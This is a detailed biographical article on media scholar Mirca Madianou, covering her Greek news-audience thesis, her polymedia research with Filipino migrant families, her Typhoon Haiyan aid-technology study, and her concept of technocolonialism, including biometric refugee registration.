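# Mirca Madianou: career and major works

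## Who is Mirca Madianou, and how was she trained?

Mirca Madianou is a media scholar at Goldsmiths, University of London, where she is a professor in the media, communications and cultural studies department. She studies how people live with communication technologies, and has done fieldwork among television viewers in Athens, among Filipino migrants in Britain and in a refugee camp in Thailand. In debates on artificial intelligence, she is usually associated with technocolonialism, her term for the way digital technology, aid structures, state power and markets together renew colonial relations of power. Her book *Technocolonialism* examines digital systems and AI in humanitarian work. According to Goldsmiths, it won the 2026 Outstanding Book Award of the International Communication Association.

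Madianou wrote her doctorate on the evening news in Greece, and her training had little to do with computers. About 6% of the country had an internet connection at the time.

### Degrees and posts

Mirca Madianou has a BA in media and communications from the University of Athens (1995), an MSc in the same subject from the London School of Economics and Political Science (LSE) (1996), and a PhD from the LSE (2002), according to her curriculum vitae on the website of Academia Europaea, a Europe-wide academy of scholars. In her doctoral thesis, *Mediating the Nation* (2002), she traces its subject to her earlier studies and work. As an undergraduate, she joined a research project on refugee identities in Greece. For her master's degree, she studied how British Cypriots in London negotiated their identities through what they read, watched and listened to. She also worked briefly in the European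 Commission's Spokesman's service in Brussels in 1997, where contact with Greek journalists led her to think about how "national issues" reach the public.

After her doctorate, she was Mellon Postdoctoral Fellow in the Department of Anthropology at University College London (UCL) from 2002 to 2004. She was then Newton Trust Lecturer in Sociology at Cambridge and a Fellow of Lucy Cavendish College until 2011. She moved to the University of Leicester as Senior Lecturer in 2011 and to Goldsmiths, at the same rank, in 2013. Goldsmiths made her Reader, the British grade just below professor, in 2015.

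Madianou probably became a professor before October 2024, but the exact date is harder to establish. *Mirca Madianou*, a profile from the International Panel on the Information Environment, calls her Professor and describes her October 2024 book as forthcoming. Academia Europaea, which elected her a member in 2018, still lists her as Reader.

She is also a co-director of the Migrant Futures Institute, a centre at Goldsmiths for research, learning and public engagement on migration. An £11.2 million grant from the Oak Foundation paid for its creation. Its first director is Bridget Anderson, a scholar of migration and citizenship who came from the University of Bristol. She took up the post in July 2026, according to Goldsmiths' *Professor Bridget Anderson appointed Director of the Migrant Futures Institute*.

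Madianou is a media anthropologist by method and choice of theory, though none of her degrees is in anthropology and only one of her posts, the UCL fellowship, was in an anthropology department. She took from the discipline the method of ethnography, in which researchers spend long periods among the people they study, observing and interviewing them. She also drew on its arguments about identity, especially those of Fredrik Barth, Michael Herzfeld and Gerd Baumann. In her thesis she criticized both fields because she thought media scholars tended to treat culture as a finished object and anthropologists tended to treat the power of the media the same way. She thanked the anthropologist Daniel Miller, later her co-author, among others for discussions.

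### The question behind the thesis

Greek television changed quickly after 1989, when deregulation let in private channels. In the 1990s these channels covered Greece's disputes with its neighbours heavily and often sensationally, and broadcasters sometimes helped organise the protests they then showed. In 1993 about a million people rallied in Athens over the name and status of Macedonia. Madianou began by asking whether television was at all responsible for such crowds, and whether it was more generally a catalyst for people's sense of belonging to the nation.

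She dropped that question because it assumes there is a single Greek nation for television to influence. Athens was also home to Turkish-speaking Greek citizens, and to Cypriots who shared the majority's language and religion but did not necessarily hold Greek passports. She asked instead what influence, if any, the media have on how people talk about themselves and the nation, and she particularly wanted to identify when open talk became closed. She borrowed her terms for these two kinds of talk from Baumann's study of Southall in west London. In "dominant" talk, people treat a nation or community as a fixed thing with fixed members, while in "demotic" talk they question those boundaries. The same person may use either, depending on the occasion.

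Richard Collins supervised Madianou's doctoral research in its first months. Sonia Livingstone, who studies media audiences, then supervised it to completion. Livingstone also led the doctoral seminar with Roger Silverstone, who was then developing a theory of mediation, the whole process by which media enter social life, including texts, technologies, audiences and the relations between them. For Madianou, this meant that a study only of how viewers interpret a bulletin would miss too much, because the process also included the satellite dish on the roof and a viewer's memory of being misquoted by a reporter.

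She set this approach against two established ways of thinking, one of which she called "strong media/weak identities". Benedict Anderson had argued in *Imagined Communities* (1983) that newspapers and novels, mass-produced for sale, let strangers picture themselves as one nation. In *Banal Nationalism* (1995), Michael Billig found the nation in small, unnoticed reminders, such as the flag on a public building. Madianou took both seriously but objected that such theories work from the top down. Billig analysed the press without asking readers what they made of it, so he could not know whether the reminders worked.

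The opposite view, "weak media/strong identities", did rest on research with audiences. Its best-known example was *The Export of Meaning*, in which Tamar Liebes and Elihu Katz compared how groups in Israel, America and Japan understood the American soap opera *Dallas*. Israeli Arabs and Moroccan Jews focused on kinship, while Russian immigrants suspected the producers of manipulation. This was good evidence against the fear that American television makes everyone alike. Madianou objected that Liebes and Katz used culture to explain the differences when culture itself needed explaining, and that they overlooked class, age and gender. She admitted that her two-way division flattened many nuances, but it shows that she wanted a design that would examine the broadcasts and the viewers together.

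### Two news stories, three groups of viewers

Madianou's fieldwork focused on two events. In October 1998, Greek channels reported that Turkish planes had violated Greek airspace during a military exercise that involved Cyprus. She chose this report because such reports were common. The other event was the Kosovo conflict of spring 1999, when NATO bombed Yugoslavia. Greece belonged to NATO, but much of its public opposed the bombing, and protests were an everyday sight in Athens. Madianou collected 40 news broadcasts, mostly from the private channels MEGA and ANTENNA and the public channel ET-1, and analysed 473 reports.

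She interviewed 72 people according to her tables, or 67 according to the introduction to her thesis. Twenty of the interviews were with groups and four with individuals.

| Viewers | Airspace incident: groups | Kosovo: groups | Kosovo: individuals | People in all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greek | 6 (22 people) | 3 (8 people) | 1 | 31 |
| Cypriot | 3 (10 people) | 2 (4 people) | 1 | 15 |
| Turkish-speaking | 3 (12 people) | 3 (12 people) | 2 | 26 |
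| Total | 12 (44 people) | 8 (24 people) | 4 | 72 |

The groups consisted of people who already knew one another, such as lawyers from one firm or housewives from one street. In the airspace study, the groups watched two of the reports and then discussed them. In the Kosovo study, Madianou showed no clips and asked people to retell the events from memory.

Alongside the interviews she did participant observation, joining in people's daily routines and taking notes, on and off until May 2001. Most of it took place in Gazi, a poor district near the centre of Athens where Turkish-speaking families from Thrace, in the north-east, had settled in the 1980s and 1990s. She arrived with no contacts and sat in the coffee houses until somebody spoke to her. The head of a local club wanted to answer all her questions himself, and in three interviews people asked her to switch off the tape recorder before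 they told her something important. She visited two households there about ten times each and met the same people in public about twenty times. She visited Greek and Cypriot homes about three times each. "Ethnography" therefore describes the Gazi research better than the rest, where she relied mostly on group interviews.

### What the viewers made of the news

The bulletins defined "we" narrowly. In the airspace reports, "we" meant Greece and Cyprus together. In many of the Kosovo reports, it included the Serbs, as fellow Orthodox Christians. The bulletins defined membership of the nation by religion and custom, with little reference to citizenship. The private channels were much alike, and only ET-1 differed from them to any degree.

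Most Greek viewers did not believe the airspace story. Men who had done their military service described the interceptions as a game that both air forces played. Others noticed that ANTENNA had filled out its report with pictures from a flight simulator. Haris, a teacher (all the names are pseudonyms), had heard from a Turkish friend that the news in Turkey was the same with the roles reversed. This is awkward for Billig's argument, because the news was full of reminders of nationhood and viewers still questioned them.

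Doing so took some knowledge, however. The high-school students distrusted journalists as much as anyone, but they had learned nothing at school about the 1974 war in Cyprus and had no other account to put in place of the news. One of them thought the exercise in the report was Turkey's. They said they were in the dark.

Greek viewers reacted differently to coverage of Kosovo. Many still called it biased, but they agreed with it. Andreas, who worked in the army, said that he knew about the bias and was pro-Serb anyway. Madianou explained the difference using Herzfeld's idea of "cultural intimacy", meaning the traits of a nation that embarrass its members in front of outsiders but give them a sense of belonging among themselves. Greeks may dodge taxes and mock the army at home, but they expect one another to present a united front abroad. According to a Greek saying, household affairs should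 stay out of public view.

Her work on Cyprus shows how she used the idea. In October 1998, the news called Cyprus the "Big Island" and presented it as a natural part of the nation. Greek viewers, who saw the airspace incident as a domestic matter, rejected this and spoke of Cypriots as "them". Thodoris, a taxi driver, said that Cyprus was no longer a national issue. "Why should we be the parents of the Greek Cypriots?" asked Stelios, who was doing his military service. Others accused Cypriots of feeling Greek only when it suited them. Six months later, when the argument was with NATO and the United States, Greeks spoke of Cyprus as a shared grievance. Sophia, a student, asked what the Americans had done for Cyprus in 1974 and answered, "They left us alone then." Her "us" included both countries. In Madianou's reading, people relax the boundary of the nation when they talk among themselves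 and tighten it when they feel that outsiders are judging them.

The comparison supports this explanation less strongly than it seems to. Madianou recruited new interviewees for the Kosovo study, so Stelios and Sophia are different people, and the example doesn't show anyone changing their mind. The tasks also differed, since one group had just seen a report and the other was summing up weeks of coverage. The Kosovo war lasted more than two months, and Madianou acknowledged that repetition may have played a part. Any of these differences could explain some of the contrast without cultural intimacy.

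Better evidence comes from people who behaved differently at home and abroad. Christos, among the sharpest critics of the airspace report, recalled a conference in Belgium where he and the other Greeks united against Turkish delegates who proposed separate representation for Northern Cyprus. Nicos, a student in London, criticised the Greek coverage of Kosovo but regretted that a former Greek minister had made the same criticism in *The New York Times*. Madianou encountered the rule herself. When Marianna, a Cypriot woman in her fifties, learned that Madianou was also interviewing Turks, she told her, "Be careful what you write about these issues abroad."

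The Cypriots were less detached from the news than the Greeks. Most of them thought that the airspace report gave too little weight to the incident, which would have led the bulletin in Cyprus. They had lived with the conflict, and some had lost homes or relatives to it. But their opinions differed. Marianna doubted that the Serbs had carried out ethnic cleansing at all. Chryssa, also Cypriot, drew the opposite lesson from the island's past and argued that Greece should respect its Muslim minority and stop trying to assimilate it. Because of such differences, Madianou preferred to explain interpretations by experience rather than by ethnicity.

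### Turkish speakers and the satellite dish

Greece recognises no ethnic minorities, only a religious one, the Muslims of Western Thrace. When Madianou told people in Athens that she was interviewing the city's Turks, they replied that there were none. Satellite dishes were the most visible sign of their presence. A Turkish journalist in Thrace described satellite television to her as the "umbilical cord" that tied the minority to Turkey, and magazines in Athens treated the dishes in Gazi as suspicious.

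Inside the houses, Madianou found that people used the satellite dish for films, football and pop videos. Nuriye, a woman in her fifties, watched only Turkish channels at home because she understood them better, and went next door to her son's house for the Greek news. Murat, who was younger, found the Turkish in the broadcasts hard to follow and mostly watched Greek television. One woman said the programmes were the same in both countries, down to the game shows. Madianou concluded that the technology did not make anyone more Turkish, and that the harm came from outsiders who assumed it did.

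People in Gazi complained that the news either left them out or lied about them. Umut said that he had been the victim of an attack and a newspaper had presented him as the attacker. After the airspace report he spoke about unemployment, about having served in the Greek army, and about a country that behaved as if he did not exist. During the Kosovo war Madianou watched coverage of the protest rallies with some young men in the back room of a karate club. They hardly spoke during the coverage, then put on a tape of an earlier television documentary about their neighbourhood and grew angry at its distortions. The same men had told her at other times that they were Greek, but one of them, Nihat, now said, "I watch this and I become a Turk", a phrase that in Greek also means to lose one's temper.

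Madianou took this as a sign that closed talk on television provokes closed talk in return. She thought the Kosovo coverage had reminded the men of all the other ways Greek society shut them out. But the documentary made them angry, and the link to the war reports is her interpretation. Her account of what they wanted has firmer support, because Umut and others talked about jobs, military service and fair treatment. These are the claims of citizens, even when the men put them in ethnic terms. She heard similar frustration from working-class Greek housewives, so it was not limited to Turkish speakers.

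### What a sample of this kind can support

Madianou chose her interviewees to vary in age, sex, class and education, and found most of the Greeks through friends and relatives. Such a purposive sample cannot show how common an attitude is in the population. She acknowledged this and said it had never been her aim. She cited the anthropologist Margaret Mead, who held that the worth of a small sample depends much less on the number of cases than on how exactly the researcher can place each informant in his or her society. She added that each of her methods made up for weaknesses in the others, and that by the end new group interviews were adding little to the earlier ones.

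The defence holds for part of what she claimed. Seventy-two well-described people are enough to refute the idea that nationalist news simply makes its audience nationalist, or that a Turkish channel produces Turkish nationalists. They are also enough to show that people can shift between open and closed talk, but not how often Greeks in general do so. "Most viewers" in the thesis means most of a few dozen. The coverage of Gazi also has gaps, because Madianou's Turkish was limited, the men declined to introduce her to women, and the women she did meet often felt unable to comment on politics. She conceded that the largest question, whether people would have reacted to Kosovo in the same way without television, could not be answered because hardly anyone in Greece knew the war by other means.

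### From thesis to book

Three years later the thesis became her first book. The older Cambridge profile, Centre for Science and Policy's *Dr Mirca Madianou*, names the doctoral research as the book's basis. In *Mediating the Nation*, Madianou (2005) described the fieldwork as a two-year ethnography of news viewing in Athens and as part of the emerging sub-field of media anthropology. The main title stayed the same, but "the politics of identity" replaced "contemporary Greece" in the subtitle. Madianou reduced nine chapters to eight, and the long discussion of method no longer had its own chapter.

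Madianou had started from the word "catalyst" and then put it aside, but she came back to it in a different sense. She argues in the book that the media help to create common spaces of communication rather than cause identities, and that these spaces often catalyse feelings of belonging in some people and of exclusion in others.

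## What did her study of Filipino migrant families show?

After *Mediating the Nation*, Madianou turned from the news people watch to the calls and messages families use to keep in touch. In *Polymedia communication and mediatized migration*, she later explained that audience research on migrants had focused on identity, and that new media had raised questions about how migrants conduct their relationships. She took up these questions at Cambridge in 2007, in a project on transnational families, whose members live in different countries. The Economic and Social Research Council (ESRC), a British public funder, paid for the study, and British Telecom paid for the interview transcripts.

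She worked with Daniel Miller of UCL, who had already written a book on mobile phones with Heather Horst. Madianou and Miller published their main results in *Migration and New Media* (2012).

The Philippines suited the subject unusually well because more than a tenth of the population worked abroad. Over a million people left each year, most of them women. The state encouraged them to go and required them to attend seminars before they left. In Manila in January 2009, Madianou heard a seminar leader tell departing workers to keep in touch with their families: "There's no excuse not to, because we all have cell phones now." Globe, one of the two big mobile networks, used the slogan "With Globe, you're always together." Madianou and Miller wanted to know whether the families agreed that phones kept them together.

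### Fieldwork in two countries

Madianou and Miller spent a year (2007–08) among Filipina domestic workers and nurses in London and Cambridge. The following winter, in four provinces around Metropolitan Manila, they interviewed some of these women's adult children and other people whose parents had gone abroad. *Mobile phone parenting* (Madianou and Miller, 2011) reports 52 interviewees in Britain and 53 in the Philippines, including 20 mother-child pairs. Madianou's later chapter gives 53 for each country. The researchers kept in touch with about a dozen of the migrants and interviewed them again in 2009 and early 2010.

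The families were separated for more than 15 years on average, according to Madianou (2012) in *Migration and the accentuated ambivalence of motherhood*. Most Filipinos in Britain visited their families about every two years, but one person in the study had gone 13 years without a visit.

### What the mothers said

Women who had left before mobile phones became common remembered having little contact with their families. A letter took up to a month, and calling home from Saudi Arabia could mean queueing for a public telephone. When Vicky (the names are pseudonyms) first went home, after six years away, her children called her "auntie" and their grandmother "mother".

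Webcams and cheap calls made a great difference to the mothers. Donna, a care-home worker in Cambridge, had left two sons and a six-week-old daughter in the Philippines. Every evening at about ten, when it was early morning there, she watched the boys on screen as they got ready for school, then sang to the baby and played peek-a-boo. She knew what her children had for dinner, reminded one son to take his asthma medicine, and had the passwords to both boys' Facebook and email accounts. At eight months, the baby pointed to the computer when her grandmother asked where her mother was. Mothers whose families had no internet did much the same by phone. Judy rang her four adult children every morning and spent about £200 a month on calls.

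The sociologist Rhacel Parreñas had argued that phones tied migrant women to their traditional role, because families now expected them to care for the household from abroad as well as pay for it. Madianou and Miller agreed that the mothers did most of the caring and that the fathers at home were noticeably less involved. But the women found caring by phone empowering. They could check whether the money they sent had been spent on the children's clothes or house repairs.

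The women also had reasons for migrating that they found harder to admit than the need for money. Greta had given up teaching because she could not afford childcare, and she felt her degree was wasted at home. As a domestic worker in London, she did much the same chores, but her family now consulted her on every decision. Madianou called the resulting conflict "accentuated ambivalence". Many mothers feel pulled between work and home, but for these women the two were on different continents.

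This helped to explain why so many stayed after they had repaid the loan or built the house. Nelia often cried when she talked about her nine-year-old son, but thought she had been right to leave as long as she supported him and kept calling. She, Greta and several others said they would not have stayed so long without constant contact. Madianou and Miller therefore suggested that mobile phones might be a cause of migration as well as a consequence. Madianou later argued more cautiously that the women stayed for personal and social reasons, and that the ability to communicate made their decision socially acceptable. This fits the evidence better, because more than half of the women interviewed in Britain had arrived by the mid-1990s, before mobile calls were cheap, and they had stayed too.

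### What the children said

The children were much less enthusiastic. Several were glad of the contact, but as many were very critical of it. Grace said that calls were "convenient" for asking whether the bills were paid or whether she was ill, but did nothing to deepen the relationship. Bea found her mother's hour-long calls irritating and looked for someone to pass the phone to. Ricardo had to lie when his parents rang while he was with his girlfriend, and complained that they still treated him as a student after he had started work. Some parents sent home toys meant for much younger children.

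More contact also brought more arguments. When 14-year-old Reno dropped out of school, his sister and grandmother hid it from his mother to avoid upsetting her. She worked it out because Yahoo Messenger showed him online during school hours, and a series of rows followed. Mothers generally said they would rather know about such things.

The cost of calls was another grievance. Calling out of the Philippines was so expensive that the networks reported seven minutes of incoming calls for every outgoing minute. Almost all the mothers kept a second phone with a Philippine SIM card so their children could text them for one peso instead of 20 and ask them to call back. Lisa's mother always called on a card that ran out after ten minutes, which left time only for practical matters.

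Other children were happy with the arrangement. Cecilia's mother, who had gone to the United States, rang every morning at about half past six to wake her and ask about breakfast. Cecilia thought her mother was a more active parent than she had been before leaving. Later they shopped online together over Skype, and Cecilia used the webcam to care for her mother through a serious illness.

Madianou and Miller explained the split largely by timing. Most of the critical children had been under ten when their mothers left, and contact was then rare and expensive, while most of the contented ones had been teenagers whose mothers left after mobile phones became common. A good relationship before the separation also helped. Because these conditions tended to occur together, the interviews cannot show how much each mattered.

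The contrast between the generations has a similar weakness. The study had only 20 matched pairs, so part of the contrast is between different families. But the pairs show why the research was worth doing in both countries. If Madianou and Miller had interviewed only the mothers, they would have formed a far more favourable view of the mobile phone.

### Polymedia

Families with a choice of media used each one for different things. Mothers liked webcams for small children, instant messages for homework, and the phone for discussing money and family problems and for finding out how a child really felt. Madianou and Miller coined the word "polymedia" for situations where people can choose among many affordable media, so that the choice itself carries social meaning.

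People have a real choice of medium only if they have access to a range of media, can afford them, and know how to use them. Madianou puts that range at half a dozen or more. The person at the other end needs much the same.

Where these conditions are missing, the reason for choosing a medium is easy to see. A daughter in the Philippines who texted instead of calling was avoiding a large bill, and her mother knew it. Once both have a good internet connection and a video call costs no more than a text, money no longer explains the choice, and the mother may wonder whether her daughter is busy, angry or hiding something. Because the daughter could have called, her mother can hold her responsible for not calling. Madianou and Miller (2013), in *Polymedia*, describe this as a shift of attention from the limits of each medium to the social, emotional and moral consequences of choosing between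 them.

Suppose a mother in London has to tell her teenage son that she can't come home for Christmas. Before mobile phones she would probably have written to him, and he would not have resented getting a letter, though he might have resented the news. Now she can text him, which is quick but leaves little room to explain, and he may feel brushed off. She can send an email, which lets her choose her words and gives him time to answer, but also spares her his first reaction. Madianou similarly says that someone may choose email over Skype to put some distance into the exchange. On a video call, the mother would see how her son took the news and he would see that she was upset too, though the call might end in tears. Because she can choose among these, he can ask why she picked one and not another.

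Someone who chooses a medium can't be sure how the other person will take that choice. In a September 2010 message, which Rall (2010) quoted on the Association of Internet Researchers mailing list, Miller wrote that one person sees texting as ideal for affection while another sees it as cold. He thought the older term "media ecology" was inadequate because it suggested that each medium fills a niche according to its properties, whereas he and Madianou had found that people saw the same medium in very different ways.

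The theory therefore goes against technological determinism, the view that a technology's properties determine its social effects. Frequent calls pleased Cecilia and irritated Bea because their families had different histories. Madianou and Miller argue that relationships and media shape each other. The technology still mattered, since a letter that took a month to arrive was frustrating no matter who had written it.

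They also had a practical reason to study several platforms at once. Some of the teenagers and young adults avoided their mothers' calls or Facebook messages by switching to other media. A researcher who looked only at Facebook would see that a son had stopped answering his mother, but not that he was emailing her instead.

### The problem of access

In a review of *Migration and New Media*, Erwin Alampay (2012), who taught public administration at the University of the Philippines, found the idea of polymedia interesting but far from the reality of many overseas Filipino workers. He pointed out that migrants in London were privileged compared with those in the Middle East or at sea, and that many children in the Philippines had less internet access than those in the cities. He thought a government that encouraged its citizens to work abroad should treat internet access as one of their basic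 rights.

Madianou and Miller acknowledged in 2011 that the new opportunities were mainly for people in urban areas who could afford them. Madianou later added that smartphones and cheap netbooks seemed to be opening up communication even for the least privileged Filipino migrants in Britain. She also limited her wider argument about migration to flows like this one.

The concession matters because it applies to many of their own interviewees. Greta's family home had no landline or internet, and wireless internet was too expensive for most participants. At the time of the fieldwork, polymedia described the nurses, whose families were mostly urban and middle-class, better than it described the domestic workers. For many of the others, it was closer to a prediction. Unequal access came up again in Madianou's later research after Typhoon Haiyan.

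### Later versions of the idea

Madianou (2014), in *Smartphones as Polymedia*, followed Filipino migrants in Britain as they moved to smartphones, which put many of their options for communicating on a single device. Being online became normal for them. Silence can then carry more meaning, because a person who always has a phone to hand has fewer excuses for not replying. Madianou also wrote of "ambient co-presence", the sense of being together that people get from constantly checking and updating social networking sites. Madianou (2015), in *Polymedia and Ethnography*, applied the idea of polymedia to research methods, arguing that researchers should follow people's relationships across media and that ethnography is the best way to do it.

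Linguists have applied the idea of polymedia to single words and symbols. Tagg and Lyons (2021), in *Polymedia repertoires of networked individuals*, studied the phone messages of multilingual migrants in British cities, tracing all of one person's exchanges over a day. Madianou and Miller had used "media" loosely to mean devices, apps and ways of communicating. Tagg and Lyons treat these as separate, nested levels, with the choice of emoji or script made within a choice of app, and the choice of app within a choice of device. For example, a work email ending "Sent from my iPhone" may come across differently from one written at a desk.

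They also show why access still matters when phones are cheap. Some of their participants of Chinese heritage used WeChat, the dominant app in mainland China, where other apps are often unavailable. Someone who didn't know which apps the other person could use could wrongly read a personal message into that choice.

### *Ethics of Media*

Madianou addressed moral questions about the media more broadly in *Ethics of Media* (Couldry, Madianou and Pinchevski, 2013), a collection she edited with the media theorist Nick Couldry and the communication scholar Amit Pinchevski. The editors start from public controversies such as the phone-hacking scandal, WikiLeaks and the Mohammed cartoons, and ask what form an ethics of media should take and whether digital media create new dilemmas. As in the work on polymedia, they treat media as a means of sustaining relationships as well as a set of central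 institutions, so their questions go beyond the conduct of journalists.

Madianou also wrote the introduction with her two co-editors. In it they ask whether protesters were right to be angry at offensive portrayals of their faith, and whether the film-makers' and cartoonists' freedom of speech has limits. They also ask what responsibility audiences have, now that they produce, circulate and "like" potentially harmful content themselves.

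## How did a study of typhoon recovery lead to technocolonialism?

Typhoon Haiyan hit the central Philippines on 8 November 2013, killing more than 6,300 people and affecting over 12 million. That year's *World Disasters Report*, a Red Cross publication, had argued that phones and social media could help survivors take part in their own recovery and hold aid agencies to account. Many agencies saw the Philippines, where most people already had a mobile phone, as the ideal place to try this.

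Madianou already knew from her work on polymedia how Filipino families used phones, and she set out to test the claim. An ESRC urgency grant funded her project, Humanitarian Technologies. She led it with Jonathan Corpus Ong of the University of Leicester, Jayeel Cornelio of Ateneo de Manila University and Nicole Curato of the University of Canberra. Liezel Longboan was the postdoctoral researcher.

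### Who gained from the technology after Haiyan

The team did ten months of fieldwork, from April 2014 to January 2015, in the city of Tacloban and on a small fishing island they call Sabay. They interviewed 38 experts, mostly aid workers, and 101 people affected by the typhoon, 63 of whom had low or very low incomes. The project's summary report (Madianou, Ong and colleagues, 2015, in *Humanitarian Technologies*) lists 102 affected people interviewed instead of 101.

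Ernie (the names are pseudonyms), who ran a business on Sabay, benefited greatly from social media. He set up a charity and raised money for it on Facebook, where he posted about hiring a fishing boat in bad weather to reach a meeting with his funders. He said his business was doing better than ever because of the publicity. Esther, the head of a badly damaged neighbourhood in Tacloban, had a basic phone and only occasional internet access. She used them mainly to talk to her constituents, rarely contacted aid agencies, and was unsure how the relief effort worked. *Finding a Voice Through Humanitarian Technologies?* (Madianou, Longboan and Ong, 2015) describes her habits as typical of 76 of the participants. Nine others had no mobile phone.

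Most agencies set up text-message hotlines for complaints and suggestions. In *The appearance of accountability*, Madianou, Ong and colleagues (2016) found that only nine of the 101 people had used any of the agencies' feedback channels. Three of the nine got a small correction, four got only an acknowledgement, and two got no reply.

Gloria, in Tacloban, was among the three. An agency had refused her farming aid because her son worked in the Middle East, and her two appeals had failed. She then texted the hotline to report a neighbour who was receiving aid without qualifying for it, and the agency took the neighbour off its list. Dolores, on Sabay, was the poorest of those who texted. Her husband earned about $2.25 a day driving a pedal tricycle, and their roof was a leaking tarpaulin. Most of the island's aid went to fishermen, so she asked an agency to help the tricycle drivers too. She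 received either an automatic reply or none at all (the two papers differ on this). When the researchers first came to her house, she thought they were from the agency, responding to her message.

Agencies treated a message as feedback only if it concerned a programme they were already running, so they counted Gloria's message but not Dolores's. The 160-character limit also left Dolores no room to explain that she was borrowing money to feed her family.

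Many people with complaints never sent them. Filipinos speak of *utang na loob*, a debt of gratitude to anyone who helps them, and one aid worker estimated that 90% of the messages his agency received were thank-you notes. Others were afraid to complain. Ben, a fisherman, said people had threatened that he would lose housing and a cash grant if he joined a protest.

Texting did work for one group of women in a Tacloban tent city. They needed new tarpaulins, and asking in person had failed, so they bombarded the local representative of the government's welfare department with text messages. The tarpaulins came within days. A community organiser from a Manila advocacy group had helped the women plan and encouraged them to speak up. Madianou and colleagues concluded that phones can help people make themselves heard only where they have this kind of support.

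### Where the messages went

In one large agency's local office, the researchers watched four staff translate survivors' texts into Tagalog and then English, remove the names and enter the messages in a spreadsheet. The staff said the spreadsheet went to Manila and then to headquarters in Europe, for use in reports supporting new funding applications. An officer who wrote monthly reports on feedback said of the national office, "I have no idea what they do with it". Madianou and colleagues argued that the system was meant to make agencies accountable to survivors but mainly helped them report to donors.

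Nine users are too few to show how often hotlines worked. World Vision alone logged over 3,000 entries in a year from its hotline and suggestion boxes, so many people elsewhere used them. The evidence about donors is better because it comes from the people who prepared the data, who had no obvious reason to belittle their own work. But the researchers relied on these people's accounts of what happened in Europe.

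After Haiyan, Madianou was much more doubtful that technology would make agencies accountable, and she wanted to know who else benefited from it. In July 2016 she began interviewing people involved in refugee aid, where agencies were collecting far more sensitive data. She soon came across a similar case, an app that a large intergovernmental agency had built so that Rohingya refugees in Bangladesh could comment on their aid. Its website listed three aims, none of which mentioned refugees: tracking outputs, monitoring projects, and sharing results with colleagues, governments and donors. One aid worker called such products "sucking apps" because they took information from communities and gave nothing back.

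The new research used different evidence. By June 2020 Madianou had done 45 interviews. *Nonhuman humanitarianism* (Madianou, 2021) lists the interviewees as aid officers, donors, business people, developers, government representatives, consultants and volunteers. She met them in cities such as London, Athens and New York, or spoke to them by video. She also took notes at 12 industry events and hackathons, where programmers compete to build something in a day or two. This gave her good evidence of why organisations adopt a system, but much less evidence of what refugees think of it.

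### Technocolonialism and its five logics

Madianou introduced the term "technocolonialism" in a 2019 article in the journal *Social Media + Society*. She defined it as the way digital developments, humanitarian structures and market forces come together and renew "colonial relationships of dependency".

For the colonial part of her argument, Madianou draws on the sociologist Aníbal Quijano, who argued that the racial hierarchies of empire outlived the empires, and on the anthropologist Ann Stoler, who writes of the "debris" that empires leave behind. In Madianou's view, aid already places mostly Western rescuers above people from former colonies. She argues that digital systems add a new way to extract value from those people, and turn old forms of discrimination into records that look scientific. She thinks technology and market forces alone can't explain why so much of this happens in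 refugee camps. For the same reason, she thinks some work on "data colonialism", a related idea associated with her former co-editor Nick Couldry, pays too little attention to the inequality between rich and poor countries. She places digital projects on a continuum of harm and does not condemn them all.

She identifies five "logics", or sets of motives, behind digital aid.

| Logic | Motive | Example |
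|---|---|---|
| Accountability | Agencies want to give people a say in the aid they receive | Feedback apps and hotlines |
| Audit | Donors want figures that prove results | Iris scans to catch people claiming twice |
| Capitalism | Companies want publicity, data and new markets | A $45 million partnership between the World Food Programme (WFP) and the software firm Palantir |
| Solutionism | People hope technology will solve a complex social problem | A 2018 Vatican hackathon on issues including migration, where one of ten judging criteria concerned the problem itself |
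| Securitization | States see refugees as a threat and want to monitor them | Host governments pressing agencies for registration data |

A single system can serve several of these at once. The Haiyan hotlines, for example, began as a tool for accountability and were later used for audit too.

Polity published *Technocolonialism* in Britain in October 2024, with 2025 as the imprint date. In the book, Madianou (2024) adds "state power" to the definition of technocolonialism. The 2019 article already included states, as donors asking for proof of results and as governments guarding their borders, so the change makes them more prominent.

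Madianou returns to these logics in the book. According to Bot Populi's *Reading Technocolonialism*, she blames solutionism and capitalism together for making experiments on vulnerable people seem normal. The book also discusses AI more than the article did. She uses the term for several kinds of system, including biometrics, chatbots, satellite imagery and models meant to predict where displaced people will go.

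### Biometric registration

In *The biometric assemblage*, Madianou (2019) argues that biometrics and AI are now inseparable, because machine-learning software processes the scans and searches for matches. This is true only of modern systems, since British officials in colonial India were using fingerprints long before computers.

UNHCR, the UN refugee agency, began scanning irises in 2002 among Afghans returning from Pakistan. If a new scan matched an old one, staff refused the claim. Between March and October, they turned away more than 396,000 of 1.8 million people as repeat claimants. UNHCR's representative said refugees could no longer argue, because "the machine can't make a mistake."

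Madianou replied that it could. Assuming an error rate of 2–3%, she estimated that up to 11,800 of those people might have lost aid wrongly. The figure is rough because she applied the rate only to the refusals. The true number could be higher, since false matches can affect any honest claimant, though other errors let repeat claimants through. Her objection to the representative's remark holds either way, because a refugee whom the software has wrongly matched needs to be able to dispute the match with a person.

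In its 2010 policy, as quoted by Madianou, UNHCR justified biometrics as "providing reliable identity authentication and preventing risks of false claims, fraud and identity theft". The agency also said scans were faster than interviews and paperwork. By 2018 it was promising refugees a digital identity they could take across borders and use to find work or open a bank account.

Madianou answers that the larger frauds usually happen in the supply chain, before aid reaches refugees. She also cites a 2016 report by the UN's internal auditors, who found that only one of the five countries they looked at used biometrics to identify people when handing out aid. Talk of empowering refugees began years after the scanning did, so she thinks it is a justification for the policy rather than the reason for it.

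This is a good argument about motives, but it doesn't show that the benefits aren't real. One of her interviewees wondered whether a "proportionately small number" of repeat claimants justified the expense, yet UNHCR's figure for 2002 was more than a fifth of all claimants. Even by her estimate of the errors, most of those refusals were correct. She doesn't compare the money saved with the cost of the system, or ask how much an identity record is worth to someone without papers.

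Her evidence on consent is stronger. Refugees who refuse to register cannot get aid, so they have little real choice. In four of the five countries, the auditors found that staff had told refugees less than UNHCR's own rules required. UNHCR missions had also given personal data to governments, including those of India and Thailand, without checking how well those governments would protect it.

In Bangladesh, for example, the government and UNHCR used a private contractor to register about 900,000 Rohingya in 2017–18. The form had no option for "Rohingya" and listed people as "Myanmar nationals", although Myanmar did not recognise them as such. A Bangladeshi minister said the purpose was to keep a record of people the government wanted to go home. In November 2018 groups of Rohingya went on strike over the identity cards, fearing that Myanmar would get the data and that they would have to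 return. The authorities responded with violence, and registration continued.

### Chatbots

Humanitarian chatbots collect less data than biometric systems and are easier to avoid. Nothing in Madianou's account suggests that anyone lost rations by ignoring one. Agencies wanted chatbots because they were cheap and could handle large numbers of routine questions.

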